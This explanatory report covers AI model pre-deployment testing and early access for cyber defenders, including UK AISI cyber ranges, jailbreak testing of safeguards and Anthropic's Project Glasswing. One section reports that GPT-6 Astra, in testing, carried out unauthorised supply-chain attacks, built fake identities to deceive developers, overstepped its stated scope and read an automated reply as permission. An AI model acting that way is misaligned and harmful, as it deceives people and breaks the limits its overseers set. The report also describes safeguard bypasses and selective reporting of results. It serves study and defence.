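# Early access and pre-deployment testing of AI models as preparation for defenders

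## What does it mean to give defenders early access to an AI model?

Early access means that selected organisations can use an AI model before its general release to customers. The term also covers access to a less restricted version that the public never gets. In computer security, a model that finds software flaws helps both defenders, who fix them, and attackers, who exploit them, so a developer may give defenders access first. Defenders include software makers, security firms, infrastructure operators and public agencies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began one early access programme, Project Glasswing, in April 2026.

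Early access often happens alongside pre-deployment testing, in which the developer or an outside body examines a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and account checks that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Early access and testing are easy to confuse because the same people may do both kinds of work in the same weeks.

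### From a flaw to an updated machine

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is the working code or method that uses it. TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)* defines both terms similarly. A vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw.

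Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the programme, gives an example that covers most of these stages. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices depend on to secure their connections. The model also built an exploit that could have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so that a fake bank site would look legitimate to visitors. wolfSSL now has a patch, but the last stage is slower and harder to see. Each device remains vulnerable until the company that built the library into the product releases an update with the patched version and the device's owner installs it.

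An attacker with the same model could have taken the first two steps and stopped there. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on AI and cyber defence, gives the example of penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weak points. An AI system that automates this work finds weak points that a defender can repair or an intruder can exploit. Other attack and defence skills are similarly related, such as hiding in a network and detecting someone hidden there.

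Attackers and defenders do not gain equally, though. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) points out that an attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to guard against all of them. A defender also has to check a machine-written patch before deploying it, which still takes human work. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that defenders have some advantages too. They choose which systems to build and which code to run, they can have an AI system review code before they deploy it, and with enough investment they can monitor their whole network. It predicts that they will eventually gain a decisive advantage in detecting intruders. These positions are compatible if attackers gain first and defenders' gains take time and money, which is when a head start would be worth having.

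Security researchers already had a custom of giving defenders time to fix flaws. Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the maker and publishes the details later, by convention after about 90 days. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' products, publishes its report 30 days after the fix if the maker ships one within 90 days, and at the 90-day deadline otherwise. Anthropic waits about 45 days after a patch that arrives before the deadline, so that users can update before attackers learn the details. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, Project Zero also tells the public within about a week of reporting a flaw that it has done so, naming the product and the deadline but giving no technical detail. The 90-day deadline is still in use, and Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*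 lists flaws reported to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

The disclosure process works only if no attacker finds the same flaw during those three months. That was a reasonable assumption when finding such flaws took rare skill, but it becomes less reasonable as more people can run a model that finds them. *Asymmetry by Design* considers a system to be among the highest-risk if it could find and exploit flaws fast enough to make the disclosure process obsolete.

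### The order of access, and three purposes

A new model usually goes first to the developer's own staff. Government evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), may get it next. It then goes to trusted partners, which are organisations the developer has approved to use it before general release, and finally to the public. These stages can overlap, and a developer may skip one. In May 2026, Mythos Preview was at the trusted-partner stage. About 50 partners were using it, and UK AISI had published test results. Anthropic was holding back a general release because it believed no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for such a model.

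Developers can also give different users different levels of access. *Asymmetry by Design* calls this "differential access" when it is meant to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, and it sketches three tiers. Makers of operating systems and other suppliers that everyone depends on would get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and vetted researchers could use it to write a proof-of-concept exploit, but not a detailed plan of attack on a given target. Everyone else would get a version with safeguards against both uses. For the most dangerous capabilities, the report proposes denying access by default, with exceptions for a few selected defenders.

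Three purposes tend to blur together in accounts of all this.

- **Measuring what a model can do.** Evaluators set the model tasks of rising difficulty. *Asymmetry by Design* recommends a UK AISI scale that runs from 0, no cybersecurity skill, to 6, the skill of a well-resourced state, and says that a model's highest level in any area should decide how tightly to restrict it.
- **Testing the safeguards.** Testers try to obtain the harmful help that the developer meant to block. The developer uses the results to retrain the model or tighten the filters.
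- **Letting others prepare.** People outside the developer use the model, or what it has turned up, to repair and protect their own systems.

Success at the first two does not bring about the third. Even if evaluators had rated Mythos Preview at the top of the scale and its safeguards had resisted every attempt to bypass them, wolfSSL would still have contained its flaw. A government can learn from a capability score that a danger exists, but a maintainer can't learn from it which line of code to change, and a refusal by one company's model does not stop an attacker from using another's. *Asymmetry by Design* lists the ways around a restriction: attackers can use openly available models just behind the best ones, steal an advanced model, or, if they are a state, build their own. It says that developers' existing measures mostly aim to prevent misuse, and that developers seldom ask whether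 defenders could safely adopt the capability. Shutting out all defenders can then produce what it calls an "offensive overhang", in which organisations grow more exposed to adversaries who already have similar tools.

Measurement and safeguards still matter to preparation. A developer needs to know what the model can do before deciding how many partners to admit, and most defenders will only use the public version, which has to wait for safeguards. Preparation also takes resources and security that testing can't provide. The same report notes that water utilities, schools and healthcare facilities often lack the staff and money to use even basic security tools, and that any organisation with privileged access becomes a target for people who want that access.

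### When a head start is long enough

The case for early access depends on a race, and it is possible to write the condition down. Let *D* be the date when defenders first use a capability and *A* the date when attackers can get a comparable one. The head start is

*H* = *A* − *D*.

For any single vulnerability, let *f* be the time that defenders need to find it, *v* the time to verify that it is real, *p* the time to write and test a patch, and *d* the time until users have installed the patch. Early access protects those users from AI-equipped attackers through that patch if

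*f* + *v* + *p* + *d* < *H*.

A powerful model mainly shortens *f*. The other terms depend far more on people, and many findings at once can lengthen them. If defenders find *N* flaws almost at once and have the staff to verify and patch *c* of them a week, the last flaw waits about *N*/*c* weeks, so its condition becomes roughly *N*/*c* + *d* < *H*. A month into Glasswing, Anthropic reported that finding flaws had become much easier, but human capacity to assess, report and patch them had not kept up. It also said that some volunteer maintainers of open-source software (software whose code anyone may read and reuse) had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Putting the worst flaws first in the queue then matters about as much as finding more of them.

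The right-hand side is mostly outside the developer's control. Attackers get a comparable capability on the earliest of three dates:

*A* = min(*R*, *C*, *L*),

where *R* is the developer's own general release if attackers can get past the safeguards, *C* is the arrival of a comparable model from anyone else, and *L* is a theft or leak. A developer can postpone *R* and guard against *L*, but it can do little about *C*. Leaks can come quickly. Stability AI meant to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in steps in 2022, first as a hosted service and later as downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

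The condition can hold for one user and fail for another, since *d* ranges from hours on a phone that updates itself to years on a machine that nobody maintains. Publishing a patch can temporarily increase the risk to users who are slow to install it, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. The sensible measure of success is therefore the share of users who are safe by date *A*. Defenders can also use the time for measures other than patching. Anthropic recommends hardened default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logging, because these improve security even if a particular patch doesn't arrive in time.

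### GPT-2: time to prepare, but for what?

The idea of withholding a model so that others can prepare predates models that could hack. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. OpenAI released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. The company called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

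The plan to release the model in stages came later. MIT Technology Review dates the change of stance to May 2019, and the releases were as follows.

| 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI added |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; the two larger models for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts; a standard agreement for sharing models |
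| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report; a detector for GPT-2's text |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI used the nine months to analyse the risks at each model size, give researchers a chance to reduce misuse, and let the public get used to trusting text a little less. During that time, four research institutions worked with the models on subjects ranging from extremist propaganda to the statistical detection of machine-written text. This one programme combined all three purposes, without much separation between them.

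The day after GPT-2 was announced, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, compared releasing such a tool without warning to publishing a zero-day. He guessed that another organisation would need at least a couple of months and perhaps $100,000 to reproduce the model, and he welcomed the delay. But he also noted that a state that wanted to run a disinformation campaign could afford the $100,000 while many of the people who might build defences could not, and he ended undecided.

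Many machine-learning researchers saw OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 as a deliberate effort to create hype and a blow to academic openness, although people in AI policy mostly approved, according to *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The digital-rights group EFF objected to hinting at dangers without backing the hints up. One researcher quoted in The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had. This matters for preparation because a defender can do little with a model that only reporters have tried. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later suggested that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors need not fear losing it after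 an unflattering finding.

By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which fits the critics' view that the danger was overstated. It does not settle the question, because until then the public had only had the smaller versions, and OpenAI conceded that it could not see every threat. The evidence on preparation is more informative. In August OpenAI estimated that a useful detector would have to be right at least 99.9% of the time, but the one it published in November caught about 95% of the full model's output. Meanwhile, more than five groups had reproduced GPT-2 by August. The delay gave defenders time, but they had nothing like a patch to work on. The comparison with 2026 is weakest on this point. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* likens Anthropic's restricted release to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in both, but it also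 reports that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, which its developers patched.

### GPT-4: expert testing before release

OpenAI, by contrast, brought in more than 50 outside experts to look for harmful behaviour in GPT-4, a practice known as red teaming, between finishing its training in August 2022 and launching it in March 2023. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI’s red team*, interviewed more than a dozen of them. Each had spent between 10 and 40 hours on the work over several months, and most were paid about $100 an hour. One, the chemist Andrew White, had used GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon.

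OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published at launch to describe the model's risks, compares an early version that had few safeguards with the version customers received. The early version gave harmful answers that the released version refused to give. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, also had early access, to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. It found the versions it tested ineffective at this. However, it could not train them further for the task, and it never had access to the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts.

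This was measurement and safeguard testing, and fairly thorough for its time. The system card says OpenAI used the experts' observations to retrain the model to refuse more harmful requests, improve its systems for detecting bad actors, and try to reduce users' overreliance on the answers. It doesn't list helping outsiders protect themselves among these uses. One tester had ordered a chemical that GPT-4 proposed in a harmless drug search, and the supplier asked for a laboratory address, then delivered the chemical to his home. OpenAI noted that suppliers needed further investigation, but retraining GPT-4 could not fix a supplier's checks.

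The omission probably did little harm in cybersecurity, because a software maker would have gained little from early access to GPT-4 in 2022. The outside specialists found that the model could explain some vulnerabilities if the code was short enough, but it performed poorly at building exploits and was less effective than existing tools at finding new flaws.

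## How do government institutes test a model before release?

OpenAI chose GPT-4's outside testers and decided what to publish about their work, but governments wanted their own testers. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a group of governments and leading developers reached a political agreement, not a legally binding one, that governments should take part in testing new models before release. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, around the same time. One of its aims, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, is to make sure that AI progress does not catch the country or the world off guard.

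In June 2023 the department responsible for the institute had one AI researcher, according to AISI (2024), and by May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. It had begun testing models before release by February 2024, and in April it agreed to test models jointly with its new US counterpart.

### The agreements

The US institute signed its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The government renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It has also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier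 AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, because evaluators can't measure how well a model could attack a test network if it refuses to try. Their agreements with CAISI also allow tests in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret information about real adversaries. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce.

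All of this testing is voluntary, so a developer can leave an institute out. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. UK AISI had tested the previous model, Mythos 5, even though Anthropic restricted both models to selected US organisations. Ticong found no explanation for the change. The Cabinet Office said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic, but neither side has said whether British testers will get the model later.

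Many details of this testing are not public. NIST's announcement does not identify the 40 evaluations or give their results. It also doesn't specify how the renegotiated terms differ from the old ones, how long evaluators get with a model, or what a developer must do about a bad result.

### One test, from access to publication

In late 2024, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They published the Sonnet results on 19 November and the o1 results on 18 December. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, explains how the British institute worked at the time.

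The version that evaluators receive may not be the final one, as with GPT-4. By September 2025, according to Ticong, Anthropic was giving government researchers systems from several stages of development, configurations it never sold, and internal security information. It also let them work with early safeguards and data from its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers.

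Time is short before a launch, so UK AISI planned its work in tiers. A worrying result in one tier triggers the next.

| Tier | What evaluators do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting |
| 2, standard | Hand-tailored attempts to bring out a model's abilities, and some expert testing | 1–2 weeks |
| 3, elevated | Full expert testing, sometimes with studies of people using the model | Several weeks |

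UK AISI called this an ideal that it was still working towards. Putting a model through all three tiers in turn would take more than a month, which is hard for a company to fit in before a scheduled launch.

The capability tasks take several forms. In the simplest, evaluators ask the model hundreds of questions, and a second AI system grades the answers against criteria that experts wrote. In agent tests, the model gets tools and a goal. UK AISI often uses "capture the flag" problems, a format from hacking contests in which the player has to break into a computer and find hidden text. These are easy to score because the model either finds the text or doesn't. Experts also question the model directly, and evaluators sometimes compare people who use the model with people who have only internet search.

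A model may score low only because the evaluators failed to bring out its full ability, so they try different instructions, add software tools, or train the model further on similar tasks. They don't score the model on the tasks they used for this tuning, because that would inflate the result. UK AISI said that it was still far from finding the limit of what a determined attacker could achieve.

In safeguard tests, evaluators look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* reports that publicly known jailbreaks defeated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards in most cases, and the institutes noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other systems. With specialist software, the same model matched and at times beat human experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. A year later,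 UK AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it had tested, but Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of forbidden requests, had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models.

The evaluators then report to the developer, but the public learns much less. At the time of Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, UK AISI had tested 22 models, which it did not name, with 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards or obtain forbidden help. It had published two detailed evaluations. It does not certify any model as safe because it considers the science too immature.

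### Simulated attacks on a company network

A capture-the-flag problem tests one skill. A real intrusion involves dozens of steps across many machines, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. To test whether a model can carry out a whole intrusion, UK AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for the model to attack.

UK AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a corporate network that takes an attacker 32 steps to take over, from first exploring it to fully controlling it. AISI estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model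 reads and writes, and the model was still making progress near that limit. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

In May, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Its first published result was 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

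The scores on The Last Ones alone can't establish that the later checkpoint was better, because ten attempts are too few to separate the two results. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 11% to 60% after 3 successes in 10, and about 31% to 83% after 6. The Cooling Tower results are stronger evidence of improvement. An improvement between checkpoints would matter for pre-deployment testing, since an institute that tests an early version may be measuring a weaker model than the one released.

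UK AISI also tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. With 80% reliability and 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. The institute fits an exponential curve to the best models' horizons over time:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ · 2^(*t*/*τ*),

where *h*₀ is the horizon at the start, *t* is the time since then in months, and *τ* is the doubling time. In November 2025 the institute estimated *τ* at 8 months, and in February 2026 at 4.7. The first figure means that horizons grow almost threefold in a year and the second almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out above both curves. But only six tasks in the set take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the set can no longer measure how far its horizon extends.

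### What a range without defenders can show

The April result is easy to misread as a 30% chance of taking over a company. For that, an attacker has to get into the network, then work from the first foothold to full control, and do so before anyone stops it. Roughly,

*P*(success) = *a* × *m* × *s*,

where *a* is the chance of getting in, *m* the chance of reaching full control from there, and *s* the chance of finishing before defenders respond. In The Last Ones the attacker starts inside and nobody responds, so *a* and *s* are both 1. The 3 successes in 10 therefore estimate *m*, and only for one small, weakly defended network. A model also loses nothing in this range by setting off alarms. If it had to work quietly, *m* might fall as well.

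UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. The model might have scored higher with a larger token budget or better tools. The institute also said that test ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

UK AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate networks for office work, administration and research. It encrypts or signs its internal traffic and runs software that blocks suspicious activity on individual machines. UK AISI did not deliberately build in a route through it. Experts at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security, reviewed the design and found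 no complete path to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The institute expected no public model to solve it in 2026.

In results from 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

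Twelve out of twelve is much firmer evidence than three out of ten, but it is still evidence only about *m*. UK AISI meant the models to break in from outside, but a misconfigured router let them reach internal services from the start. Although they had no passwords, the range again began close to *a* = 1. It had automatic protection but no security team, and *s* remained unmeasured. The institute had also switched off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. The range didn't include the cloud services that real companies mostly rely on, though it also left out the neglected old systems they have.

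Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He thought the newest models probably can break into some British organisations unaided. He expected such attacks to be detectable, but detection only helps if someone responds in time, and a five-hour attack could be over before staff read a weekend alert on Monday morning.

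### Attacks that nobody asked for

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, UK AISI tested how often the model attacked systems that it had no permission to attack. The institute, whose report is dated 28 September 2026, ran the tests in a simulation with no internet access, after earlier tests had reached real systems. It also switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

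GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local systems were in scope, but the model still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets outside that scope.

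UK AISI says the main weakness of the test is that the model may have noticed that the environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result, which could push the figure up or down. After reading the transcripts and considering earlier incidents, the institute thought it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite, and the company described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, published by Socket, a company that sells software security, quotes OpenAI's figures, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Both sets of results can be right, since they come from different tasks and conditions. But OpenAI's launch announcement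 included only the favourable results, and the supply-chain findings appeared only in the longer system card. This is a good reason to have outside testers who choose their own tests and publish the results themselves.

### The safeguards of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners, and Fable 5 went to the public. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept ordinary customers from using the hacking skills of Mythos 5, so testing Fable 5 largely meant testing those safeguards.

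Anthropic used several layers of safeguards. It trained the model to decline dangerous requests, added classifiers, and analysed usage afterwards for patterns of misuse. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that only just gets past them tends to produce something innocuous. This also annoys users with legitimate work.

In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff tried to get past the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), they spent thousands of hours in total, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. The company still expected that someone would eventually find one, and it aimed to make such a jailbreak very expensive to produce.

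Three days after the launch, the US government restricted access to both models after learning of a narrower bypass. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor because less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

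Testers spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which is fairly strong evidence that universal jailbreaks were hard to find but weak evidence about narrow ones, because there are so many more of those. Deciding which narrow jailbreaks matter is the harder problem. Anthropic and its partners have proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon finding would score low on added ability if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right.

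Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic. It reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but this is a developer relaying a favourable verdict on its own product. A published account from CAISI that gave the hours spent and the kinds of attack tried would be stronger evidence.

### Do the institutes have enough people and computing power?

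Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's CSET, told CNN that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power that large technology companies have for rigorous testing (Gold, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). She thought the May agreements could help by providing more resources.

UK AISI's figures, though from a different institute, give some idea of where the shortage matters most. At the median price, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range cost about $2,000, which any government can afford. Building the range took five months of specialist work, and the models beat it the first time the institute tried them on it. The scarce resource here is people who can build the next test fast enough. Computing power matters more for the breadth and depth of testing, since models often do better with a larger token budget and an institute that limits tokens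 to save money will underestimate them.

The agreements give the institutes access they could not get elsewhere and some expert help from other agencies. Anthropic went further on 30 June, promising US evaluators earlier access to models and safeguards, technical staff to work beside them, and a significant allocation of computing power. This answers much of Ji's objection, but it makes the tester more dependent on the company under test. The old worry that auditors might lose access after an unflattering finding applies here too. UK AISI lost early access to Mythos 5.1 a few weeks after reporting unauthorised behaviour by Mythos 5. Nobody has shown that the report led to the loss of access, but a voluntary system offers little protection if it did.

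Private evaluators can provide additional staff for testing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that OpenAI announced with four of them in November 2026. Apollo Research gets access to selected models, including unreleased ones, and looks for signs that they covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Goodfire analyses models during training, and Transluce looks for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Depending on the task, the evaluators can also see source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. This access is deeper than a few days with a finished model, but OpenAI chose the evaluators. Their work also mostly concerns the behaviour of OpenAI's models and the company's controls, so defenders elsewhere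 may benefit only indirectly.

### Did the findings change anything?

The effect of testing is clearest in safeguards. Government testers' findings led Anthropic to change its defences in 2025, according to Ticong. In June 2026, CAISI tested the new Fable 5 classifier before Anthropic restored public access, although the finding that prompted the change came from Amazon.

It is hard to find a case where an institute's capability result stopped or delayed a release. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model mid-month. The results came out about two weeks later. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That defence is fair if the safeguards hold. OpenAI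 also released GPT-6 Astra after UK AISI found that the model had carried out unsanctioned attacks. OpenAI did hold back a later Astra model that went beyond the scope of its tasks, but it based that decision on its own tests.

Some findings reached defenders. TRT Haber reports that the prime minister saw the Zero Energy results before publication, and the NCSC issued advice alongside them. It told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists further steps, such as disconnecting systems that don't need the internet, fixing vulnerabilities in exposed systems within hours, and taking old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new but said it had become more urgent.

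A security manager can use that to argue for money and staff, and a hospital or council can act on it without access to any model. But it's general advice, whereas tests on real products can give their makers specific flaws to fix. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security evaluator Irregular, describes tests on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved, but it found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some in widely used software.

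## How did Anthropic's Project Glasswing give defenders a head start?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, in which about 50 organisations would use Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work while the public got no access. This gave the model to the people who make real products, whereas evaluators can test only a few of those products themselves. In the head-start formula, the project brought forward *D*, the date when defenders first have the capability, and postponed *R*, the date of Anthropic's own general release.

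### Why Anthropic held the model back

Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company spent 24 hours checking that an early version would not damage its internal systems before letting staff use it widely on 24 February, the first time it had run such a check. Its tests then showed that the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Anthropic announced the model publicly six weeks after the internal release, by which time many partners had been using it for several weeks.

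In the announcement, Anthropic argued that many flaws survive for years because few people have the skill to find them. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many applications use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine. Anthropic expected such skills to spread soon, possibly to people with no interest in using them safely. Withholding one model could therefore only delay that spread, and the company wanted software makers to use the delay to fix flaws.

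Anthropic's red team, the staff who probe its models for dangerous abilities, published technical details only for flaws that already had patches. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but it stops matching if anyone changes the text. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can use the hash to check that it had them in April. The hash doesn't prove that a flaw is real or serious, so at first outsiders had to take most of the "thousands" of zero-days on trust.

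The system card describes a more controlled comparison, in which Anthropic gave its models crashes that the older Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser and asked them to turn one into a working exploit. In earlier work, Opus 4.6 had done this only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did far better over 250 trials. Nearly all of its successes used the same two flaws, but it still beat the older models when Anthropic removed them. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, which is meant to contain attacks, so it covered only one step of an attack on a Firefox user.

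No rule required Anthropic to withhold the model, including its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and the system card rated catastrophic risks as low overall. Anthropic could therefore also decide when to release the model. It planned to test new cybersecurity safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first, and to release Mythos-class models once the safeguards were good enough.

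### Partners, money and terms

The announcement named eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. This choice makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with few partners, because the maker of an operating system can fix a flaw for everyone who runs it.

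Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Split evenly among 50 partners, the full $100 million would give each $2 million, enough for 16 billion output tokens at that price. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups, with $2.5 million going to the Open Source Security Foundation and its Alpha-Omega project and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

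The terms limited partners to cybersecurity work. Anthropic expected them to search their own code for flaws, test compiled programs without seeing the source code, secure individual machines, and run penetration tests. Partners agreed to share information and good practice with each other as far as they were able, which leaves each company considerable discretion over what to share. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, and it published a first update on 22 May.

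Anthropic monitored partners' use of the model with classifiers that look for three kinds of activity: those that are almost never legitimate, such as writing computer worms; those that have legitimate uses but could do great harm, such as developing exploits; and those that are mostly harmless, such as looking for vulnerabilities. The classifiers flagged all three but blocked none, because defenders often have to write an exploit to find out whether a flaw is dangerous. Anthropic relied on choosing partners carefully and monitoring them to prevent misuse. For models on general release, it planned to block the first kind of activity entirely and the second in many or most cases.

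### What the partners do with it

Software makers mostly use the model to scan their own code. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic infrastructure, used it on its most critical systems. Many partners also have the model write patches. They have it check new code before release too, which keeps some flaws from reaching users and will remain useful after the head start ends.

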